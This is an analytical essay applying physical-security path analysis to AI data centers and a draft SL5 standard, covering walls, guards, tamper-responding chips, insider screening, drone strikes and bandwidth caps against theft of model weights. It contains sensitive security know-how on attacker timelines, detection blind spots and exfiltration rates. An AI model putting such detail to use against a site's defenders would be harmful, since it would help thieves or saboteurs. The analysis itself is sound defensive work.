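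The sensors may also detect intruders too late. The draft asks for sensors at entry points and motion detection inside the room. Intruders who cut through a wall between two doors might not trigger a sensor until they step through the hole, and by then the wall's delay is over.

The table shows how much these details matter. Its times are invented. A saboteur needs 30 seconds to cross the hall and 60 to wreck the equipment. Thieves need 30 seconds to cross, 60 to open a cage, 120 to pull out a server and 60 to leave. Each time has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its mean, as in the earlier worked path, and the table assumes that the alarm always reaches the guards.

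| Wall holds for | Alarm sounds when | P_I for sabotage, 5 min response | P_I for theft, 5 min response | P_I for sabotage, 15 min response | P_I for theft, 15 min response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | cutting starts | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 60 s | cutting starts | 0.06 | 0.62 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 300 s | intruders step inside | 0.01 | 0.38 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |

A site with a reinforced wall, a sensor on it and guards five minutes away would stop most thieves and about three saboteurs in four. If the site's only sensor were a motion sensor inside, it would stop almost no saboteurs. A vibration sensor on the wall would probably cost much less than a stronger wall, and a similar sensor saved the bank in Berlin's Wedding district.

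With a response time of 900 seconds, the probability of interruption in the first row falls about as far as it did for the earlier worked path, from 0.77 to 0.04, so none of these walls would suit an operator who relies on distant police.

Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise version 0.1 considerably, so they could still add delay times. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, but construction is one of them, and a company that builds a plasterboard hall this year can't easily turn it into a vault in 2028. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy paper, warns that operators are building at an unprecedented rate and that the new sites aren't on track to resist advanced state attackers.

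### The attacker, the racks and the guards

A path analysis would need several inputs that the draft leaves out, starting with a design-basis threat. A figure of 1,000 experts covers the whole operation, most of which would be remote, so readers can't tell from it how many people would come to the building or what they would carry. The NRC's public description of its design-basis threat does cover the attackers' weapons and vehicles.

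Few states would risk an open armed assault on American soil in peacetime. A state would more likely spend money on preparation, such as building a copy of the wall to practise on, buying the same racks, and recruiting an employee. This preparation shortens every delay on the path. In the earlier example, better tools and an insider cut P_I to 0.10. A planner could define several threats, such as a gang that wants to resell chips, a state team that wants to leave no trace, and armed saboteurs in wartime, and calculate P_I for each.

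Timed tests would have to establish how long racks and cages delay an intruder. The draft requires shielded racks for machines that process protected models, but it rates the shielding in decibels, while a path model uses delay times. A heavy metal enclosure would presumably slow an intruder somewhat. Data center technicians could easily give a first estimate, because they routinely replace servers and know how long it takes with the right tools, though thieves who don't care about damage would be faster.

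The response force is the weakest input. The draft doesn't specify how many responders must arrive within five minutes, or whether they carry weapons. An American nuclear plant currently needs at least ten armed responders. In most states, private guards elsewhere have roughly the same power to detain people as any other citizen, and the law generally doesn't allow deadly force just to protect property. If the guards can only watch and call the police, they don't interrupt the attack, and the model should use the police response time. Even if the guards do fight, there may be too few of them. Sandia's table gives four responders against seven attackers a P_N of 0.06, so even with a P_I of 0.98, overall effectiveness would be about 0.06.

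Someone also has to check that the finished site works. Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site security manager certifies the Red Zone, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. At Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, planners analyse the threats, their capabilities and the site's protection (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Protection Planning*, 2026). The laboratory's security staff must then test a security system's performance before it can be certified, according to another chapter of the same engineering manual (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). An AI company could adopt the same testing rule without waiting for a government accreditor.

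Other plans for AI also depend on the building's physical security. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to monitor AI computing without exposing confidential data, and lists physical security, including access controls, as a prerequisite. If nobody has measured how well the guards and walls work, the reliability of such a scheme is uncertain too.

### Hardware that erases its own keys

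Designers can build the response into the machine instead of bringing guards to the intruder faster. Software can keep a model's weights encrypted in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to compute with them, which makes the chip a target. A tamper-responding module surrounds the sensitive parts with sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires that breaks if someone drills through it. When a sensor triggers, a small circuit inside the module erases the encryption keys, leaving the intruder with only the chips and encrypted data.

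In the model, the response time falls from minutes to a fraction of a second, so almost any delay is long enough. The critical detection point moves to the last moment before the intruder reaches the key. If the sensors detect 95 percent of attempts to open the module, the intruder gets the key at most 5 percent of the time, however far away the nearest guard is.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper protection wherever a chip handles secret data unencrypted, and say the response to tampering may include erasing the data. They leave the choice of mechanism to each company. They require a recognised certification level for the network encryptors between sites, but name none for the chips that run the models.

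Buying such chips is the bigger problem. Thiergart and colleagues report that commercial makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their AI chips are meant to resist, and that new security features take years to develop. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly says that trusted execution environments, the protected areas of memory in today's processors, were not designed for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. The agenda proposes a "secure weight module", which nobody can buy yet, that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary. The module would run no general-purpose software and accept only a small set of commands, such as a request for the model's answer to a question.

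The sensors inside a module need the same kind of testing as sensors on a fence. To show a 95 percent detection rate at 95 percent confidence, testers would have to attack 59 modules and have the sensors detect every attack, and they would probably ruin most of the modules. At an assumed $40,000 each, the modules would cost about $2.4 million, which is little for a company spending billions. But the result would apply only to the methods the testers tried, and an attacker with $1 billion could buy the same module and practise on it for years.

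False alarms are more disruptive when the response is automatic. If a site had 10,000 modules and each one erased its keys by mistake once in 50 years, the site would have about 200 accidental erasures a year, or roughly one every two days. Staff could handle that if each erasure stopped only one module and they had a safe way to reload its keys. But if one alarm erased the keys for a whole hall, a nuisance alarm would shut down the hall. Comer and Young accept intermittent operation, which would make such interruptions easier to tolerate.

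Erasing keys also doesn't stop sabotage. A saboteur can quickly halt the work by setting off the sensors meant to protect the model from theft. The owner can recover if the keys are stored somewhere else, but a thief may then go after that copy.

### People and parts that come through the gate

Employees and contractors can reach the racks without raising an alarm, like someone who knows the combination to a classified container. Under the two-person rule, a colleague serves as the sensor. If 2 percent of the cleared staff would help a foreign state, two people picked at random would both be willing in 1 of 2,500 cases (0.02²). But a foreign intelligence service doesn't recruit at random, and it could look for two friends on the same shift. The rule also depends on the second person understanding what the first is doing, which is hard to guarantee when the job is replacing a circuit board.

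Thiergart and colleagues sort a company's positions into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and the company screens them again every 13 months. The screening copies the government's background questionnaire, but a private company can use only sources it can lawfully access. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this screening may not be enough against the attacker they assume, and that companies may need the government's help.

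According to NIST's draft, hardware at the largest sites fails daily or even hourly, so escorting repair contractors takes a lot of work. If a contractor visits once an hour for half an hour and two cleared people go along, escorting takes 24 person-hours a day, or three full shifts. That seems manageable, but keeping the escorts attentive over many repairs may be harder.

A component with a hidden flaw gets in even more easily, because staff bring it in themselves. The American Security Project notes that power distribution units, cooling controllers and fire suppression controls come from a small number of vendors with opaque supply chains. American companies also buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid cooling parts from Chinese manufacturers. Walls don't delay such a part, so inspection before use is the only chance to stop it.

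The SL5 draft calls for x-rays, material analysis and electrical tests on critical hardware. It also calls for companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to check that their security features work. A sample is weak protection against an attacker who alters only a few chips. If a company tests 5 percent of a delivery that contains ten altered chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With a single altered chip, the chance is 5 percent. Even if the sample includes an altered chip, the test may not reveal the change.

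Sabotage doesn't require getting into a Red Zone either. According to Mint's *Decoded*, damage to power distribution or cooling can disable a data center even if the servers are undamaged, and much of that equipment stands outdoors. Replacing it may take a long time. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that China, which makes many of the generators and transformers, could delay shipments of spare parts after an attack. A data center operator could list target sets, as nuclear plants do, and would probably rank a transformer yard above some server halls. Thiergart and colleagues name availability as a goal but leave open how far to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that Red Zones share.

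### Strikes from a distance

The model assumes that an attacker has to cross the site, but the drones that hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 flew over the fences and doors. Amazon runs its cloud region in the Emirates as three zones, so that one can fail without stopping the others. The strikes significantly impaired two of the three zones, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*, and water from fire suppression caused further damage.

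Mint reports that in September Amazon said it couldn't restore data stored only at two of the damaged sites, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or surviving copies. More than six months after the attack, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline.

Attacks on data centers then spread to the war in Ukraine. On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed hosting company MiroHost's data center in Kyiv. In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The one at Kaluga covers about 130,000 square metres and draws 63 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that several modules there went out of service,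 though nobody had confirmed that the data center was the intended target. A one-gigawatt AI site would draw about 16 times as much power and would probably be easier to hit.

An analyst could still draw a timeline for a drone. If radar detects it ten kilometres away and it flies at 50 metres a second, the defenders have 200 seconds, and the site's barriers add nothing to that. Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* reports that aviation law usually forbids jamming or shooting down drones without official permission, and that some newer drones send no radio control signals to jam. A private operator could therefore detect the drone in time and still have no lawful way to stop it.

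Operators can reduce the damage without weapons. An analyst at the Uptime Institute told Stokel-Walker that they could put protective screens around generators and ventilation units, and hang nets to make aerial reconnaissance harder. Officials in the Emirates have raised the possibility of building underground or placing drone defences near the sites, but underground construction would add to an already enormous cost. In *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, Rajic (2026) wants policymakers to consider how to protect the buildings. Air defence seems the clearest case for government involvement, since normally only a government can provide it.

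The SL5 draft came out in the same month as the Gulf strikes. It includes physical intrusion as a way to attack a site but doesn't mention strikes from a distance. The omission matters a great deal for availability and for any company that plans to build near a conflict. It matters less for theft, because wrecking a server hall with a drone doesn't give the attacker the weights.

Spare capacity elsewhere has worked best so far. MiroHost lost its building, but only about one customer in 20 suffered, because the company had reserved computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. An AI company could protect its models the same way, but they would be somewhat harder to keep secret. The SL5 draft requires each group of machines that handles the weights to stay in one building, and large transfers between groups to go on encrypted drives. Every spare copy would therefore have to be carried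 between buildings, and the second building would need its own guards.

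## Where the model fails for weights that can be copied

The timeline of detection, delay and response suits things that a thief has to carry away, but a thief can copy model weights and leave the originals running in the data center. This changes when the theft ends, what the owner can notice afterwards, and how much a barrier helps. Part of the timeline still applies to weights, and the SL5 draft relies on it for its outbound bandwidth cap.

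### Nothing is missing afterwards

Thieves who take a server still have to get out of the building, but someone who copies files over a network has finished as soon as the last byte arrives. An inventory the next morning would show every file and server in place.

Nuclear sites count their material partly because guards and sensors may miss a theft. Sicherman's *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries* calculates how soon checks such as a daily look at the storage area, a monthly inventory and a yearly audit would reveal a loss. He gives four reasons to want this late detection: it can explain an alarm, expose a hoax, speed up the recovery of the material, and provide assurance that nobody has stolen anything.

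Copying removes at least two of these benefits. Police who find stolen plutonium have recovered it, but if they find stolen weights on a computer, they can't show that no other copy exists. An inventory can't show that nothing was stolen, because copying doesn't change the count. Investigators can still use records of who read the files and how much data left the network to explain an alarm or expose a hoax.

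The best-known leak of weights involved LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers. In March 2023, someone posted a link to the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the weights and building on them.

More recently, in September 2026, someone offered code for sale that looked much like the code leaked from the French AI company Mistral in May, as Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*. Mistral denied a new break-in. If it was the same code, it was still in circulation four months after the leak. The case also shows why exposing a hoax is useful, since Mistral had to work out whether the code came from a new theft or the earlier one.

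After a theft, the owner also loses control over how people use the model. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic recently did with users whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. People who run a model on their own hardware can remove its safeguards. The article is about models that companies publish deliberately, but the same would be true of a stolen one.

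An interrupted theft of weights can also leave the thief with part of the model. Burglars who flee from a half-drilled safe have nothing, and the bank can repair the door. An intruder who loses access after copying 60 percent of the weights keeps that portion, which may be worth much less than the whole model, but the owner can't get it back.

### A software flaw costs time only once

A TL-30 safe should take every pair of burglars about 30 minutes of tool work to open, no matter how many safes of that model they have opened before. A software flaw may take months to find, but anyone who knows it can reuse it on every system that has it.

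Suppose that finding a flaw takes 2,000 hours and using it takes ten minutes. Attacking 100 companies then takes about 2,017 hours, or 20 hours each, while breaking into 100 safes at 30 minutes each takes only 50 hours. But the attackers spend the 2,000 hours working on their own computers, where no victim can detect them. Like the three months of digging in Fortaleza, that work happens too early to give defenders time to respond. Each company has only ten minutes to notice the attack and stop it.

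A patch makes attackers start again, but it often comes too late. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It estimates that attackers began exploiting flaws on average seven days before the software maker released a patch.

Criminals have also shortened the delay between stages of an attack by dividing the work. One group breaks into a network and hands the access to another, which steals data or demands a ransom. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. A path model using task times from 2022 would therefore overstate the time defenders have by about eight hours.

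### Many attempts from far away

Guards can usually arrest a burglar they interrupt, but defenders who interrupt a remote intruder normally only cut off the access, and the intruder can try again from another country. *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (Spey and Rogozinski, 2024) includes this in a simulation for the US Navy, in which an expelled intruder has to start again with a new weapon, such as another piece of malware or a different stolen account.

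A high probability of interruption (P_I) is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If defenders stop 95 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 14 times has a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴). A burglar rarely gets that many tries at the same vault. The true chance of success in 14 attempts may be lower because defenders learn from failed attempts.

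Remote attackers can also use several routes at once, whereas path analysis assumes that an intruder takes only one. If a company has four independent routes to its weights, each with a P_I of 0.95, the analysis gives 0.95, but an attacker who tries all four has a 19 percent chance of success. Attackers on the ground could do the same with four teams, but each team would need its own people and equipment and would risk capture.

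### Monitors that miss the same intruders

EASI assumes that sensors miss independently. That is already doubtful for fences and doors, and it is even more doubtful for network monitoring, where the same method of hiding may work every day.

Sicherman found the same problem with repeated checks for missing nuclear material. An insider who falsifies one inventory will probably manage to falsify the next, and an employee who carries out the daily check alone can make it useless. In his example, a daily check has a 50 percent chance of finding the loss on the first day but, if it misses, only a 10 percent chance on the second. He fits a curve on which the chance falls to about 7 percent on the third day and 5 percent on the fourth if the earlier checks also missed the loss. The total chance of detection over four days is about 60 percent, compared with 94 percent for four independent checks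 at 50 percent each.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, gives the general formula. It deals with repeated attempts to resolve security questions with AI, but the mathematics also applies to repeated chances to notice an intruder. If Θ is the chance of success per attempt, which varies from case to case, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

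C(n) = 1 − E[(1 − Θ)ⁿ]

where E is the average over all cases. As n grows, C(n) approaches 1 minus the share of cases in which Θ is exactly zero. If 20 percent of intruders are invisible to the monitor, detection can't exceed 80 percent, even after a thousand days.

The average success rate and the correlation between attempts aren't enough to determine this ceiling. The paper compares two scenarios in which both are 0.1. In one, every case has some chance of success, so detection eventually approaches 100 percent. In the other, nearly half of the cases have no chance, so detection levels off at about 53 percent. A company that tested its monitor for a few days might be unable to tell which scenario applied.

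### Time-based security

The idea of measuring computer security in minutes is almost 30 years old. The security writer Winn Schwartau set it out in *Time-based security explained* (1998) and in a 1999 book, *Time Based Security*. Schwartau cites bank vaults as a model because their makers can say how long a torch needs to get through the wall. His rule is

P > D + R

Protection time (P) is how long the defences hold, detection time (D) is how long the defenders take to notice the attack, and reaction time (R) is how long they then take to stop it. The condition P > D + R can be rewritten as P − D > R, which is the same condition as for interrupting a burglar.

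In an article for Times Higher Education, Schwartau called a network's protection, P, "unmeasurable" because software has unknown flaws, administrators misconfigure it, and a test result applies only to the moment of the test. He therefore set P to zero and added the detection and reaction times to get the exposure time, E = D + R. In his example, a monitoring system detects an attack in ten seconds. It takes two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a computer, and two more to fix the problem. The company is exposed for 9 minutes 10 seconds, and its managers have to ask how much damage an intruder could do in that time.

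This question suits weights because the answer depends on how fast an attacker can copy them out. But the rule uses a single figure for each time, ignoring variation, and barely covers attacks that pass through several layers. *book review.time based security*, on the security website Attrition, praises the book's practical examples but finds its chapters on layered and sequential defences too short to convey their importance.

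### How fast intruders move and how long they stay

A detection time of ten seconds was very optimistic. In *When to Invest in Security?*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) looked for real values of P, D and R in a public database of 5,856 security incidents. Only 150 hacking and malware incidents had an exact discovery time, and the average was 198 days. Only five had an exact time for the data theft.

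| Incident | Data left after | Victim discovered it after |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 2 days | Some days |
| July 2011 | 7 days | 10 days |
| July 2013 | 2 days | 15 days |
| November 2013 | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| April 2015 | 2 months | 1 year |

The thieves finished before discovery in at least four of the five cases. Farhang and Grossklags consider this a very preliminary result and call the available data on timing insufficient. The database covers only incidents that became public, so it probably misses thefts that a company stopped in time.

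Newer figures come from companies that sell security services. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Criminals averaged 29 minutes in 2025, which CrowdStrike describes as 65 percent faster than in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data began leaving within four minutes of first access (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*).

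Defenders are much slower. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median dwell time, or time before an intruder is noticed, was 14 days, up from 11, and 122 days in espionage cases. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who settle in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which often lack the usual monitoring software. Intrusions using the BRICKSTORM malware lasted almost 400 days.

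A dwell time of 14 days is about 700 times as long as a breakout time of 29 minutes, so most of these networks would be insecure under time-based security. The comparison overstates the gap because breakout is only an early step in a theft and the two companies investigate different incidents. A company that matched Schwartau's example of 9 minutes 10 seconds would stop an average criminal before breakout, though not the fastest. Shortening detection time would therefore help most companies far more than reacting faster.

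### Path analysis for networks

MacDonald, Clements and colleagues (2013) tried to extend path analysis directly to networks in *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* by adapting the program ATLAS. Their prototype, the Physical and Cyber Risk Analysis Tool (PACRAT), represents rooms and network zones as areas on one map. Each connection between areas has safeguards with a delay and a detection probability. A simulated intruder moves quietly until the first detection and quickly afterwards. The defenders win if they respond before the intruder finishes.

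PACRAT can show attacks that cross between the physical and cyber domains. An intruder who reaches the server that controls the door locks can open every door on the site, which a model of the building alone would not show. In one test, the analysis showed that a site was more secure than its operators believed, because its alarm and access systems were separate.

The digital inputs are the weak part of the model. MacDonald and colleagues published only illustrative values, acknowledging that measured values for digital safeguards are not widely available. They gave identical figures to a firewall, two-factor login, and a program that checks devices joining the network. Each has a detection probability of 0.25 and delays a hurrying intruder twice as long as a careful one, which makes little sense. The model also covers only one intruder at one site and can't include every connected system.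 The targets they describe were a switch at an electrical substation and an object that the intruder had to carry out, so neither case tested copying data.

In *Cyber Threat Modeling And Validation*, a 2019 Sandia presentation, Vugrin, Cruz and colleagues tried to produce the missing kind of number for one small step. They simulated an intruder searching a power company's network for vulnerable devices while a monitoring program watched the traffic. They ran the attack 1,000 times on virtual machines, much as a physical security team sends test walkers past a sensor, and compared the results with a mathematical model of how the chance of detection rises over time. Even this "simple" example was more complex than they had expected. A full path to a model's weights would need such a test for every step, repeated whenever the software changed.

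Spey and Rogozinski avoid these details by giving the defenders a fixed chance of detecting the intruder in each time step. They found the resulting pattern consistent with more than 1,200 real intrusions, but they fitted separate curves to intrusions recorded in days, weeks, months and years, which allows the chance of detection to differ between groups. The 150 incidents that Farhang and Grossklags studied also suggest that the chance varies, with some intruders easy to find and others very hard. If the chance were constant and discovery took 198 days on average, 26 percent of discoveries should come within 60 days and 63 percent within 198. The actual shares were 33 and 72 percent.

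### Delay made from bandwidth

Time-based security lacks a protection time that the defender can know in advance, and the SL5 draft proposes a way to create one. Thiergart and colleagues put all machines that work directly with the weights in an isolated part of the network, the Weight Enclave. Hardware at its boundary limits how fast data can leave. Someone copying the weights over that link then needs at least

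delay = size of the weights ÷ maximum outbound rate

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so it could leave over a 100 gigabit per second link in 80 seconds, well within Schwartau's exposure time. At 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) it takes about 22 hours, and at 1 Mbit/s about 93 days. A software flaw doesn't shorten these times as long as the hardware limit on bandwidth holds. That limit is probably the closest thing a network has to a door rated in minutes.

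The delay helps interrupt a theft only if someone notices the theft. Suppose defenders have a 10 percent chance each day of detecting the copying and can then cut the link at once. The last column assumes that 20 percent of attackers use traffic that the monitor never sees.

| Outbound cap | Time to copy 1 TB | Caught in time | Caught in time, if 20% are invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 9% | 7% |
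| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 62% | 50% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 99.99% | 80% |
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 2.5 years | Almost 100% | 80% |

Reducing the cap from 100 to 1 Mbit/s makes a theft that would probably succeed almost certain to fail, but only if the monitor can detect the attacker. For other attackers, a longer delay doesn't raise the chance of detection. If a different kind of monitor could detect half of them, the maximum chance of detection would rise from 80 to 90 percent.

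### Whether 10 percent a day is realistic

The result depends heavily on the assumed daily chance of detection. Sicherman's example included almost the same assumption, that every check after the first has a 10 percent chance of success. Daily checks would then be practically certain to find the loss within 60 days, which people who worked at nuclear sites considered too optimistic. On his fitted curve, where the chance of success keeps falling, the chance of detection within 93 daily checks is about 83 percent.

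Published dwell times suggest lower detection rates for networks too. The next table converts them into a constant daily chance of detection. The last row uses an example by Spey and Rogozinski, who calculate that an average stay of two years implies about a 0.23 percent chance of detection per working day.

| Typical stay | Daily chance of detection | Caught in time at 1 Mbit/s | Caught in time at 0.1 Mbit/s |
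|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption above | 10% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| Median of 14 days, all intrusions | 4.8% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Median of 122 days, espionage | 0.57% | 41% | 99.5% |
| Average of two years | 0.23% per working day | 12% | 72% |

The espionage row applies to weights because the SL5 draft assumes an attack by a state. At 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who stays for the median 122 days has time to copy about 1.3 terabytes, more than the whole model. That cap looks nearly perfect if the chance of detection is 10 percent a day, but it would fail more than half the time at the rate implied by real espionage cases.

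The true detection rate at an SL5 site could be much higher. Mandiant's figures come from companies whose networks carry all kinds of traffic, whereas a Weight Enclave would run only approved software and send out little data. Someone copying weights at the full permitted rate for weeks should stand out there. But nobody has published detection rates for such a site, and Mandiant's figures may overstate detection because its sample includes only companies that eventually found their intruders. A company could measure its own detection rate with unannounced staged thefts. The draft requires exfiltration tests but sets no frequency.

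Kutscher warns that many companies delete their logs after 90 days. If a thief copied the weights at 1 Mbit/s, a company with that policy would delete the records of the first days of copying before the theft was complete.

### A rate is not a total

A cap of 1 Mbit/s still lets almost four terabytes out in a year. An operator who monitors only the rate would see nothing unusual, because the traffic never exceeds the limit. The draft therefore also calls for tracking how much data has left, monitoring, and a response plan, with the cap as a backstop if those fail.

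Thiergart and colleagues expect the cap to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". This can be true for information that loses its value, although it contradicts the rule that delay counts only after detection. If a stolen model would be obsolete within a year and copying it takes two and a half, the cap protects it without any alarm, even against the 20 percent of attackers whom the monitor can't detect. A steel door can't do this because nobody builds one that holds for years. The argument is weaker for a model whose dangerous abilities would still matter after better models exist.

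Regular resets can also limit an intruder who goes unnoticed. Farhang and Grossklags model a defender who restores the system to a safe state at fixed intervals without waiting for an alarm. If a reset every 30 days removed the intruder, they could copy at most 324 gigabytes per stay at 1 Mbit/s, about a third of a one-terabyte model. They would have to get back in three times to copy the rest. Resets don't recover data that has already been copied, so the owner still has to track the total amount that has left.

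### Which models a cap can protect

The cap only works if the weights are much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and ask for other controls where it doesn't hold. The cap can't be lower than the legitimate traffic, so that traffic limits the delay the cap can provide. Suppose each token, the word fragment a language model produces at each step, takes up four bytes.

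| Output per day | Data per day | Lowest workable cap | Time to copy 1 TB at that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 4 GB | 0.37 Mbit/s | 250 days |
| 10 billion tokens | 40 GB | 3.7 Mbit/s | 25 days |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4 TB | 370 Mbit/s | 6 hours |

These figures are averages, and a real service would need a higher cap for busy hours, which would shorten the times. A company that serves the public on the scale of the last row sends out data equal to four times the size of its model every day, so a cap would add almost no useful delay. The draft is mainly for a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, where the output could be much smaller.

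Companies can also lengthen the delay by reducing the data that leaves the enclave. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them out, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. If removing the reasoning cut the output by 90 percent, the company in the middle row could lower its cap to 0.37 Mbit/s, and copying the model would take 250 days instead of 25.
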